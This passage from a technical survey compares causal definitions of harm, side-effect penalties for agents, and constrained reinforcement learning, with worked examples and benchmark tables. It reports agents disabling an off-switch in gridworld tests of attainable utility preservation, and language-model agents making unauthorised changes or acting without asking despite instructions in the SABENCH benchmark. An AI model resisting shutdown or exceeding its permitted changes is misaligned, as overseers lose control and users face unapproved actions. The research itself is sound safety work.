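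Beckers and colleagues' main objection to the default action is that, with "no treatment" as the default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody, even though half its patients die. Under their own definition, the hospital harms 46% of its patients, because 92% of those who die would have survived on at least one of the treatments. The objection is decisive against a rule that only minimises harm. It is weaker against the rule that Richens and colleagues propose, which also counts utility and selects Treatment 2 over no treatment for any λ below 3.

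They also describe a doctor who prescribes the standard medicine to a patient who then has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If the standard medicine is the default action, the calculated harm is zero, yet the doctor clearly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues reply that a default action is a baseline for a particular question. To find out what the medicine did, one should compare it with no treatment, and that comparison shows the harm.

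In return, Richens and colleagues argue that the rival definition blames people for harmless acts. In their example, a soldier is drowning while two enemy snipers watch. One will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies, as he would have whatever the officer did. But if we imagine a rescue while holding fixed that the first sniper did not fire, the soldier lives, so the officer's inaction counts as a cause of the death. The default must be better than death, or the sniper who fired would have done no harm either. H3 does not rule out harm here, because it excludes only alternatives that would have been worse, and a rescue attempt would have been equally bad. The definition therefore implies that the officer harmed the soldier, which is doubtful, although the same method gave the right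 answer for the drone.

Two more of their cases concern the default utility. In the first, Alice keeps her golf clubs, not knowing that Eve will rob Bob unless he is holding one. To count the robbery as harm, we must set Bob's default above being robbed, but then Alice also harmed him by not giving him a club as a present. In the second, Alice steals some money from Bob and a sympathetic colleague gives him the same amount. Bob ends up where he started, so if that is his default, H1 fails and the theft doesn't count as harming anyone. To get the right amount of harm, we would have to raise Bob's default by the amount Alice stole.

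Another objection is to the comparison with every option. Treatment 1 counts as harming 16% of patients only because another drug would have worked better for them. Doctors would normally call it less effective for those patients, not harmful. A doctor also could not have known who those patients were, so the definition compares her choice with one that required information she lacked. Richens and colleagues accept that this standard may be right for a doctor who can see everything relevant about the patient.

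Beckers and colleagues object in turn that a modeller can tailor the result by choosing which causal routes to count, but their own definition leaves similar room for tailoring. Suppose Veronica pulls Betty from a river and breaks her arm. If the model's only options are this rescue and no rescue, there is no harm. If it also includes a rescue that spares the arm, the answer depends on whether Betty's default is being unhurt or being left to drown. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that users need guidelines for choosing options, variables and defaults, and do not expect there to be a single correct model. The choice of variables matters even with two options. With separate variables for drowning and for the broken arm, like those for the two crashes in Bob's case, we could hold "Betty drowns" fixed at false and conclude that the rescue harmed her, though not strictly.

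### Medication or surgery

An example from Beckers and colleagues shows how much the default matters when an agent minimises expected harm. Medication keeps a patient stable but does not cure her (utility 0.5). Surgery kills her with a small probability *p* (utility 0) and otherwise cures her (utility 1). In the table, *p* is 1%.

| Option | Expected utility | Expected harm, default 1 | Expected harm, default 0.5 |
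|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0 |
| Surgery | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

If the patient regards anything short of full health as unacceptable, the default is 1 and surgery does less harm. If she has been on the medication for some time and is used to it, 0.5 is a reasonable default, and medication does less harm. The default affects only the harm of medication. The harm of surgery is 0.5*p* in both columns, because a patient who dies in surgery would have had 0.5 on medication.

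For a default of 1, the paper gives a harm of 0.5 for medication and *p* for surgery. These figures are the full shortfalls from the default and omit the formula's limit to what the alternative would have delivered, but the ranking is the same with or without that limit. For a default of 0.5, the paper attributes both results to medication, but 0.5*p* is the harm of surgery.

Beckers and colleagues welcome the flip because they think it captures the idea that one should not risk a terrible outcome when a good enough one is guaranteed. But the flip does not depend on the size of *p*. With a default of 0.5, an agent that minimises expected harm refuses the operation even if it kills one patient in a billion, because cures do not offset harm. They define benefit separately, as utility above a second, possibly higher threshold. If that threshold is also 0.5, surgery has an expected benefit of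 0.495 and an expected harm of 0.005. The agent then needs to weight harm against benefit, as Richens and colleagues do with λ.

A default that falls as a patient gets used to being ill is also uncomfortable, since it weakens her claim to a cure. But people do seem to judge this way. Beckers and colleagues cite experiments by Rigoli and others in which participants chose differently between identical gambles depending on whether the setting was low or high in value. Rigoli's team explained this by a change in utilities, and Beckers and colleagues suggest that a shift in the default would explain it equally well. *What it means for an event to harm* (2024) defends a historical baseline on principle, as part of a causal account of harm. The designer of a medical system still has to choose between a default of 0.5 and one of 1, and that choice determines whether the patient has the operation.

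### Rounding small probabilities to zero

Averaging can also conflict with what people want. In Beckers and colleagues' example, driving at the speed limit carries a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident per trip, and driving at 80% of the limit halves that risk. A fast, safe trip has utility 1, a slow, safe trip 0.9 and death −1,000,000. With a default of 1, the expected harm is about 1 at the speed limit and 0.6 at the lower speed. A car that minimises expected harm would therefore drive slowly, but most people prefer a car that drives at the limit, even after hearing the figures.

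The authors' remedy is probability weighting, an idea from decision theory. A function *w* replaces each probability with a weight between 0 and 1, and the agent minimises

weighted expected harm = Σ w(P(circumstances)) × harm(circumstances)

If *w* maps a probability of 1 in 2,000,000 to 0 and near-certainties to 1, the fast car has a weighted harm of 0 and the slow one still has 0.1. Minimising weighted harm therefore selects the fast car, which is the one buyers prefer.

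People do not always round small risks down to zero. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer found that road deaths rose as a result. A common explanation is that people underweight rare events when they judge from experience and overweight them when they judge from a description. On this account, drivers underweighted the risk of a fatal crash because most had never had one, and overweighted the risk of a hijacking because they had read about the attacks.

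The weighting function has some support as a description of behaviour, though *w* has to change from case to case. This support does not settle whether the function belongs in a safety constraint. Beckers and colleagues suspect that underweighting partly reflects a genuine preference for accepting higher risks from activities that people consider part of normal life. They leave policy-makers to weigh that preference against the evidence of error.

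Rounding to zero looks indefensible for an agent that acts on a large scale. If a fleet makes a billion trips, driving at the limit leads to about 1,000 deaths and driving more slowly leads to about 500. A rule that evaluates one trip at a time with this *w* counts none of them. Buyers may be entitled to accept the extra 500 deaths for faster journeys, but a constraint should still count them.

The formula also has a technical flaw. It weights the probability of each set of circumstances separately, so the result depends on how finely the model divides them. Suppose a drug kills 1% of patients, and the model lists 20,000 genetic causes of the fatal reaction, each with a probability of 1 in 2,000,000. The speed-limit *w* reduces each of these probabilities to zero, so the formula counts the drug as harmless. Weighting the total probability of death would avoid this, though it would still neglect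 any sufficiently small total.

### Adding up harm across people

An agent whose actions affect many people needs a way to combine the harms to each of them, and the obvious way is to add them. Beckers and colleagues argue that, with suitable defaults, even a simple sum avoids a well-known problem for utility maximisers. Suppose Billy, who is healthy, walks past a hospital where five patients will die without transplants. Killing him for his organs would save all five, so maximising utility seems to require it. They argue that if everyone's default is to continue in their current state of health, taking the organs harms Billy, while leaving him alone harms nobody.

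That conclusion holds only if "current state of health" means, for the five patients, the course of their illness without a transplant, which is death. If their default is staying alive, leaving Billy alone causes five outcomes below the default and has a total harm of 5, against 1 for killing him. So the example depends on the same kind of default that the paper criticises in the case of the two treatments, where it implies that a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. One can defend using different defaults in the two cases, since patients have a claim to available drugs and no claim to Billy's organs. But this defence takes the defaults from a theory of rights, and the definition of harm only applies them.

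The other analysis does not depend on that default. It adds a penalty α to the total harm if some group's average harm exceeds the population's average by more than β. The model must list these groups in advance, and they can be very small, such as every set of up to five people. Suppose staying alive is the default for all six people in the story, α = 10 and β = 0.5. Killing Billy gives him a harm of 1 against an average of 1/6, so the penalty applies and the total is 11. Leaving him alone gives each patient a harm of 1 against an average of 5/6, which is within the limit, so the total is only 5 and Billy is left alive.

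The answer changes if we count the whole town. Among 10,000 people, the average harm is close to 0 under either policy, so each dying patient is as disproportionately harmed as Billy. Both policies therefore incur the penalty. The totals become 11 for killing Billy and 15 for letting the patients die, so the rule favours killing him. Beckers and colleagues describe their proposal as a sketch and note that when every policy harms some listed group, the comparison reduces to comparing plain sums of harm. This will happen often in a large population with small groups on the list, because any policy that lets someone die will trigger the penalty.

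They also use weighting to resolve a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. He claims that most people consider one premature death (A) a greater harm than 5,000,000 moderate headaches (B), B a greater harm than 5,000,000 people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death (C), and C a greater harm than A. These judgements form a cycle, so no assignment of numbers to the three harms fits them all.

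Beckers and colleagues point out that Norcross describes C in two different ways. When he compares it with the headaches, the risk comes from driving to buy headache medicine, which people treat as negligible. When he compares it with the single death, the risk comes from poisonous gas over a city, which people overweight. If the two risks are given different weights, the cycle disappears. This explains the judgements well, but an agent that copied those judgements would assign different harms to two policies that each kill five people on average.

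Norcross adds that people would still consider the single death worse than the headaches even if there were many more headaches. One suggested explanation is that the dead person is a group of one who bears a disproportionate share of the harm. A fixed penalty only raises the number of headaches needed to outweigh a death. For the death to rank as worse than any number of headaches, α would have to grow with the population.

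### The cost of computing harm

Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an action harmed someone under this definition is DP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one may take very long. A DP problem requires both finding such a solution and proving that a second problem has none. Here the program has to find an alternative action and a set of variables to keep fixed (AC2), and show that no smaller part of the action would serve as the cause (AC3). With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ sets to try, which is about a million for 20 variables and 10¹⁸ for 60. No known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

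Computing the amount of harm is FP^NP[log n]-complete. A program could find the amount by repeatedly halving the list of possible values, checking each time whether the harm is at least the middle value. Ten checks are enough for 1,000 possible values, but each check requires a hard search.

The authors think the amount of computation is tolerable. Many models of interest have few variables with few values, so a program can try every combination. Large policy models often treat many people alike, so the program need not examine each person separately. The but-for test, which they say often suffices, requires only checking each alternative action. In their leading example, however, both treatments harm 16% of patients under the but-for test, so the agent loses its reason to prefer Treatment 1.

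Richens and colleagues consider the definition unusable for most machine learning, where actions and outcomes are often continuous and too numerous to list. They note that even their simple model of drug doses does not fit, because the definition assumes finitely many values. The objection seems overstated for that model, which has one action and one outcome and so no intermediate variables to keep fixed. A program could compare a few hundred doses on a grid. The objection is much stronger for an agent that takes many steps in an environment with hundreds of interacting variables.

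There is some evidence that analysing actual causation is manageable for small physical tasks. *Robot pouring* describes a complete analysis for a robot that sometimes spills what it pours. The researchers used neural networks to estimate causal probabilities, identified which action settings had caused a spill, and selected alternatives to prevent one. They used a probabilistic extension of the definition of causation from which AC1 to AC3 derive. Spilling is a single, easily measured outcome, so the robot needed neither a default utility nor a way to add up losses to different people.

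Another way to reduce the computation is to simplify the definition. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* presents a formula for the causal account that applies when an outcome is either good or bad. The formula measures how often the agent's decision would have led to the bad outcome in cases where a baseline decision led to the good one. With no treatment as the baseline, this gives 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.2 for Treatment 2. The formula requires no search over variables, but it cannot detect preemption. It excludes the drone's case because the refugees would have died under the baseline too.

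## Side effects in tasks of many steps

The causal definitions apply to one action at a time and rely on a model that already contains whatever might go wrong. An agent that tidies a warehouse or manages an inbox takes thousands of actions, and its designer cannot list everything they might damage or everyone they might hurt. Methods for limiting side effects are meant to discourage any disruption that the task does not require, without needing such a list. However, most of them measure change to the environment instead of loss to a person.

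### Conditions on a plan

The earliest attempt still relied on a list. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagine a software robot that deletes irreplaceable files when its user tells it to bring disk usage below 90%. To prevent this, they add two kinds of condition to a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal.

- dont-disturb(*C*): if *C* holds at the start, it must still hold after every action in the plan. To protect files that have no backup, *C* is "the file is on tape or still exists", for every file.
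- restore(*C*): if *C* holds at the start, it must hold again at the end, unless the goal itself requires otherwise. This suits a robot that has to decompress old mail files to search them.

A dont-disturb condition overrides the user's order, and the order overrides a restore condition. Neither condition requires the robot to repair faults that existed before the order.

Before adding an action to the plan, the planner compares each of the action's effects with each dont-disturb condition. Suppose the action would delete a paper that exists only on disk. The planner can copy the paper to tape first, or reject the deletion and look for another way to free space. If there is no safe way, it refuses the order. For restore conditions, the planner first finds a plan that reaches the goal and then adds clean-up steps, dropping any it cannot achieve. It may therefore leave a mess that a different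 plan would have avoided.

Weld and Etzioni assume that the robot knows the initial state completely, that every action has a predictable result, and that only the robot changes the world. The conditions work badly without these assumptions. If the tape drive silently fails once in 10,000 copies, no fixed sequence of copying and deleting can guarantee that the paper survives, and the definition provides no way to specify that a risk of 1 in 10,000 is acceptable. If a colleague decompresses a file while the robot is working, the restore condition requires the robot to compress it again, because it was compressed at the start.

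### Reward minus a penalty for change

Later researchers mostly replaced the conditions with a penalty in a Markov decision process. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form. At each step *t*, the agent receives

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

where *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the actual state, *s′* is a baseline state, *d* measures how far the two differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, a robot walks around a vase, because breaking it would save only a few seconds, but still breaks eggs when someone asks for an omelette.

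The baseline does the job that the default action does in the definition of harm. In a long task there are several candidates:

- the starting state, meaning the world as it was when the agent began
- inaction from the start, meaning the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything
- stepwise inaction, meaning the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

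### A vase on a conveyor belt

A variation on Krakovna and colleagues' examples shows how each baseline can go wrong. A conveyor belt carries a discarded vase to a waste bin, where it breaks at step 3 of a 20-step task. A vase that the robot puts on the belt breaks three steps later. Let *d* be 1 at every step where the vase is broken in one of the two states and intact in the other, and let β be 1. The robot has one of three jobs. Each cell of the table gives the robot's total penalty for the behaviour we want, followed by the total for the behaviour we do not want.

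| Job (wanted / unwanted behaviour) | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Stepwise, present state only | Stepwise, with rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep the floor (leave the vase / take it off the belt) | 18 / 0 | 0 / 18 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Rescue a vase discarded by mistake (keep it off / put it back) | 0 / 16 | 18 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 2 |
| Clear a vase from the floor (put it on a shelf / on the belt) | 0 / 17 | 0 / 17 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

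With the starting state as the baseline, the sweeping robot scores higher by taking a vase that the factory meant to throw away. This is called interference. In Krakovna and colleagues' version, the robot takes a dish of sushi off the belt before a customer can eat it. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) later gave an exact definition, under which there is an incentive to interfere if some policy scores higher than the default policy when the task reward is set to zero. In the vase example, doing nothing scores −18 and taking the vase scores 0.

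Using inaction from the start as the baseline removes that incentive but gives the robot a reason to undo the rescue, which researchers call offsetting. The vase would have broken without the robot, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. If the rescue earns a reward of 50, the robot is left with 32 after penalties if it keeps the vase safe, but 48 if it collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt.

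Stepwise inaction counts each change once, when the robot makes it. But a robot that puts a vase on the belt has not broken anything yet, and by the time the vase breaks, doing nothing at that step would not have saved it. The penalty is therefore zero throughout. The usual remedy is a rollout, which uses a model to simulate doing nothing from both the state after the robot's action and the state after inaction, then compares the futures. The last column compares them at step 20, where the wanted behaviour has the lower penalty in all three jobs.

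Rollouts still fail in another case from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper. A robot must open a door to leave the house, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot incurs the penalty when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the robot has no incentive to close the door. Under the measure in the table, closing it would add 1 to the penalty, because doing so changes the default outcome.

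The 2020 paper therefore recommends inaction from the start as the baseline, which gives the robot a reason to close the door but also a reason to put the rescued vase back. Both acts return the world to how it would have been without the robot. We want the robot only to close the door, because the draught was an accident and the rescue was the purpose of the job, but neither baseline specifies which effects were intended.

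Doing nothing can also be a dangerous default. A car on a winding road soon crashes if it takes no action. Krakovna and colleagues point out that, with stepwise inaction as the baseline, the car would not be penalised for spilling a passenger's coffee, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but someone who knows that the task is driving has to specify it.

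### Measuring change without naming the vase

The measure in the table works only because we told the robot that the vase matters. More general measures depend on what the agent could still do. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state *y* from state *x*, defined as the expected value of γ^N under the best policy for getting from *x* to *y*, where *N* is the number of steps and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. The simplest penalty is 1 − R(s_t; s′_t), the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. It reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible change, so a robot that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking more.

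Krakovna and colleagues instead average the loss of reachability over all states:

d_RR = (1/|S|) Σ_s max{0, R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s)}

Under this measure, called relative reachability, the penalty grows with the damage, but each further broken vase adds less to it. Suppose that each vase can stand in four places or lie broken, that the robot can move intact vases freely, and that γ is 1. Breaking one vase puts four-fifths of all states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.8. A second broken vase raises the penalty to 0.96 and a third to 0.992. The third vase adds only 0.032, so a robot that has already broken two has little reason to spare the rest. One proposed remedy is to give some states more weight than others, which could reduce this problem but would again require someone to specify what matters.

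Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalise the idea from reaching states to pursuing goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions R_1, …, R_n, which can be random. Q_i(s, a) is the most reward, after discounting, that the agent could expect to collect under R_i if it took action *a* now. With ∅ for doing nothing, the agent maximises

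R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

Suppose the agent could collect 10, 6 and 4 on three auxiliary goals after doing nothing, and 10, 1 and 4 after walking through a vase. The penalty is λ × 5/20, or about 0.17 at the paper's usual λ of 0.67. The designer does not have to know which goal involves the vase. The hope is that an action that damages the unknown correct objective will usually also damage some of the random ones.

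AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. If doing nothing would lead to a shutdown, disabling the off-switch increases what the agent can achieve, so a measure that counts only losses would not penalise this. However, penalising gains also discourages useful improvements. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalises only changes for the worse.

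Neither formula includes a term for people, so an injury counts only if it changes what the agent can reach or achieve. A household robot that told the neighbours what was in a resident's private letters might incur almost no penalty, although the resident would have lost something that matters to her.

### Tests in simulated worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baseline and measure in gridworlds, which are small maps of squares. They scaled the results so that 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. In the sushi world, relative reachability and attainable utility scored 0 with the starting state as the baseline and almost 1 with either form of inaction. In the vase world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98, while one using discounted relative reachability with inaction from the start as the baseline scored 0, so a penalty with a badly chosen baseline was much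 worse than no penalty. The researchers tuned β separately for each penalty and world, using a performance score hidden from the agent. A designer who cannot say what counts as a side effect would not have that score.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, including versions of the vase and off-switch problems. It passed all five tests when it used stepwise inaction, rollouts and a penalty for changes in both directions. Changing any one of these features caused a failure. AUP failed the vase test with inaction from the start as its baseline, the off-switch test when it counted only losses, and both the off-switch test and a test of interference with the starting state as its baseline. In the world where the researchers varied the number of random auxiliary rewards, five were enough to prevent side effects. These agents planned with a perfect model of each world. A version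 that learned without a model, and so had no rollouts, disabled the off-switch. When λ exceeded 1, that version never finished its task, because finishing would have ended its ability to do anything else.

AUP also worked, though less consistently, in a much larger environment. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested it in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earned reward for creating or removing certain cells, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed green cells, which its reward ignored. The results below compare AUP, using a single auxiliary reward learned from random exploration, with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

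| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy version | 28% | higher |
| Create cells, more green cells nearby | 63% | lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove cells | about 75% | similar |

A simpler penalty, for every cell that differed from the starting state, often prevented more side effects than AUP on the three tasks where nothing else was changing. On the task with random new cells, the simpler penalty usually left the agent with no reward, as expected with a starting-state baseline. AUP's performance depended heavily on the size of its penalty, and at high values the agent stopped moving.

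*Learning to Undo* (2025) estimates which actions are reversible and adds an operation that rolls back mistakes. It reports that, in two small benchmark environments, this method had over 99% fewer catastrophic failures and illegal actions than ordinary Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, and earned 55–66% more reward. Most of the gain came from the rollback, so the result applies only where an agent can undo its actions.

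### Language-model agents

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers working on language-model agents have mostly looked for side effects when evaluating models and have seldom penalised them. Overman and Bayati (2026) do penalise them in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. Nobody can compute attainable utilities for an open-ended text environment, so they replace the values Q_i with scores from overseers. The penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for an action and for a cautious baseline action.

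They also adjust λ during use, adding η(ℓ − α) after each step. Here ℓ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, α is the target violation rate, and η is the step size. With both α and η at 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01, so nine clean steps cancel one violation. Over a long run, this keeps the violation rate at or below about one in ten, provided a large enough λ always makes the agent choose the baseline action and that action is safe.

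The test used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with ethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions, and five overseers based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them. In ten runs of 100 steps of one game, the results were:

| Setting | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
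| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |

These games have no "do nothing" option, so the baseline was the available action with the fewest violations. Separate calls to Sonnet 4.5 identified the violations, so the controller limits only those that this model can detect. Overman and Bayati add that a long-run rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

Some recent work again uses lists to define side effects. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) counts an action as having side effects if it changes a listed external component, such as a ledger or a production database, compared with a null action, and the agent cannot freely and immediately reverse the change. Under this definition, sending an email has side effects but internal reasoning does not.

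*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) lists the changes an agent may make, rather than those it must avoid. Its benchmark, SABENCH, contains 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, each with a set of permitted changes. A program replays the agent's actions and flags any other change. For example, an agent asked to reply to a customer about an outage might also post an unauthorised comment on the internal ticket. Across 11 models, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorised change, with rates ranging from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

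Of the runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change. This overstates how often agents do damage while completing a clear task, because it includes runs on ambiguous requests. The right response to those requests was to ask a question, but the benchmark counts every such run as meeting the goal. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. When a request was ambiguous, the models acted without asking in 38.8% of runs, despite an instruction to ask.

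Unauthorised changes were about twice as common when the item was part of a series or thread, or had related records in another tool, as when it stood alone. The benchmark recorded changes visible to people outside the organisation in 7.6% of all runs, but it does not estimate how much anyone lost.

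## Limiting harm when the probabilities are known

Overman and Bayati's controller limits how often an agent breaks a rule, regardless of how much damage each violation does. A designer could instead limit the average harm, or the harm in the worst cases. These limits can lead to different actions even when everyone agrees on how harmful and how likely each outcome is.

### Three actions under different rules

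Suppose an agent must take one of three actions, and that the harms and probabilities below are correct.

| Action | Reward | Possible harm | Expected harm | Chance of any harm | CVaR (worst 5%) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 with probability 0.01 | 1 | 1% | 20 | 100 |
| B | 8 | 5 with probability 0.3 | 1.5 | 30% | 5 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 2 for certain | 2 | 100% | 2 | 2 |

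Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average harm in the worst stated fraction of cases, here the worst 5%. For A, the worst 5% consists of the 1% of cases with a harm of 100 and another 4% with no harm, so its CVaR is 100 × 0.01/0.05 = 20.

In the next table, *R* is the reward, *H* is the harm, E is an expected value and P is a probability. Under each limit, the agent takes the permitted action with the highest reward.

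| Rule | Formula | Permitted | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | maximise E[R] | A, B, C | A |
| Penalty | maximise E[R] − λE[H] | A, B, C | A |
| Limit on expected harm | E[H] ≤ 1.2 | A | A |
| Chance constraint | P(H > 0) ≤ 5% | A | A |
| CVaR limit | CVaR(H) ≤ 10 | B, C | B |
| Worst-case limit | largest possible H ≤ 3 | C | C |
| Strict priority | minimise E[H], then maximise E[R] | A, B, C | A |

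Each rule contains a moral judgement. Under the penalty, as in Richens and colleagues' harm-penalised utility, a large enough reward can always outweigh the harm. In this example the weight given to harm doesn't affect the choice, because A has both the highest reward and the lowest expected harm.

No reward can justify exceeding a limit on expected harm, but harm below the limit does not affect the agent's choice. If a fourth action offered a reward of 9.9 and no harm, the agent would still take A for the extra 0.1. The limit also treats a 1% chance of a harm of 100 like a certain harm of 1, which makes more sense for small, frequent losses than for an irreversible injury.

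A chance constraint limits the probability that harm exceeds a threshold, but not how far harm exceeds it. Action A would still meet the 5% cap if its possible harm were a million, while C fails although its harm never exceeds 2. The result also depends on the threshold. If the agent may instead exceed a harm of 10 with a probability of at most 0.5%, A fails, B and C pass, and the agent takes B.

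A CVaR limit accounts for both severity and probability, but someone has to decide what fraction of cases counts as the worst. At 5%, A's CVaR is twice the limit. At 10%, it equals the limit of 10, so the agent goes back to A. CVaR equals the expected harm when the fraction is 100% and approaches the worst-case harm as the fraction shrinks towards zero.

A worst-case limit ignores probability, so it would exclude A even if the harm of 100 had a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring. Since almost any real action could conceivably end in someone's death, the limit is usable only with a model that leaves out remote possibilities.

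Under strict priority, the agent compares rewards only between actions with equal expected harm. It chooses A here, but if it could also do nothing, with no reward and no harm, it would.

A designer can impose several limits at once, but together they may rule out every action. The limit of 1.2 on expected harm excludes B and C, and the CVaR limit excludes A, so an agent subject to both needs a fallback.

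### Constrained Markov decision processes

For a task with many steps, the limit usually applies to the total. A constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP) adds to an ordinary MDP a cost c(s, a) for each action in each state, which can be any measure of harm, and a limit *d*. The agent looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t)] subject to E[Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ d

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) credits the model to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman and describes this type of limit as the most widely adopted in safe reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error under safety requirements. The discount factor γ applies to harm as well as reward. With γ = 0.99, an injury 100 steps from now counts for 37% of the same injury now. A designer who thinks later injuries matter as much should not discount the harm.

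When the probabilities are known and the states are not too numerous, a linear programme solves the problem exactly. A linear programme maximises a weighted sum of variables subject to limits on other weighted sums. Here each variable x(s, a) is the expected number of times, after discounting, that the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. The programme is

maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d

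and, for every state *s*, Σ_a x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′)

where no x(s, a) is negative and p₀(s) is the probability of starting in *s*. The last condition makes the visits add up: the agent can act in a state only as often as it starts or arrives there. In the solution, the probability of taking action *a* in state *s* is x(s, a) divided by the sum of x(s, ·) over all actions.

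For example, the delivery robot from the first section finds a person in a doorway. Driving on bumps the person with probability 0.1, and the person leaves during each wait with probability 0.5. Each wait reduces the reward by 1, each bump counts as 1 unit of harm, expected harm is limited to 0.04, and there is no discounting. Let *y* be the expected number of times the robot drives at the person and *z* the expected number of waits. The robot faces the person once at the start and again after, on average, half of its waits, so y + z = 1 + 0.5z. The limit requires 0.1y ≤ 0.04, so *y* is at most 0.4 and the smallest possible *z* is 2 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.2.

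So whenever the person is in the way, the robot should drive on with probability 0.4/1.6 = 0.25. It then bumps 4% of people and waits 1.2 steps on average, compared with no bumps and two steps if it always waits for a clear doorway. The best policy under a limit on expected harm is often random in this way. The robot drives at some people and waits for others in the same position, only because the limit allows a few bumps.

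The robot can bump a person at most once, so the limit of 0.04 on expected bumps is also a 4% limit on the probability of a bump. More generally, if the first harmful event counts as 1 and later ones count as 0, the expected total harm equals the probability that harm ever occurs. Limits on the probability of ever reaching a bad state, which engineers often write in temporal logic, therefore fit into the same framework. Limits on the CVaR or on the chance of exceeding some total are harder to handle, because the right action can depend on how much harm the agent has already done, and the state then has to include a running total.

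The other method uses a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty λ on each unit of cost. The agent maximises reward minus λ times cost, and we look for the λ at which the total cost meets the limit. In the doorway, driving on at once scores −0.1λ and always waiting scores −2. Driving on therefore scores higher when λ is below 20, and waiting scores higher when λ is above 20. At exactly 20 every mixture of the two scores the same, including the policy that drives on a quarter of the time. This λ also measures how much reward the agent gains per unit increase in the limit, so raising the limit by 0.01 saves 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 waits.

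Learning algorithms use the multiplier when they have no table of probabilities or face far too many states for a linear programme. They improve the policy a little at the current price, estimate its cost *C*, and then update the price:

λ ← max{0, λ + η(C − d)}

where η is the step size, as in Overman and Bayati's controller. In the doorway, this procedure switches back and forth. With λ just below 20 the robot drives at everyone and bumps 10% of them, which raises the price, and with λ just above 20 it bumps nobody, which lowers it. Only the average over many rounds is 4%. Larger problems show a similar instability. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, with a cost limit of 25, most of the algorithms it compared struggled to find a consistently safe policy because of oscillations near the limit.

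### How well learned policies keep to their limits

Tomilin and colleagues tested eight learning methods on eight types of simulated robot task, each at three levels of difficulty. Seven were safe learning methods, and the eighth was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm on which most of the others build. Each method trained for 500 million steps. The robots had to reach targets or walk forward while avoiding hazards, staying below a speed limit or keeping certain feet off the ground. Each violation added to a cost, and the limit was 25 per episode.

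| Method | Treatment of cost | Tasks within the limit | Tasks (of 24) with the best reward among safe methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ignores it | 12% | 2 |
| PPOCost | subtracts it from the reward | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | adjusts its price during training | 96% | 2 |
| FOCOPS | bounds expected cost in each small policy change | 83% | 6 |
| P3O | raises a penalty while the cost is too high | 71% | 8 |

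The comparison between PPOCost and PPO-Lagrangian is the most useful one for a designer choosing between a penalty and a limit. At the easiest level, both stayed within the limit on 88% of tasks. At the hardest level, PPO-Lagrangian did so on every task and PPOCost on only 25%. A fixed penalty that produces acceptable behaviour in one setting may be far too low in another, whereas an adjustable penalty can rise. The trade-off was performance, since PPO-Lagrangian rarely had the best reward.

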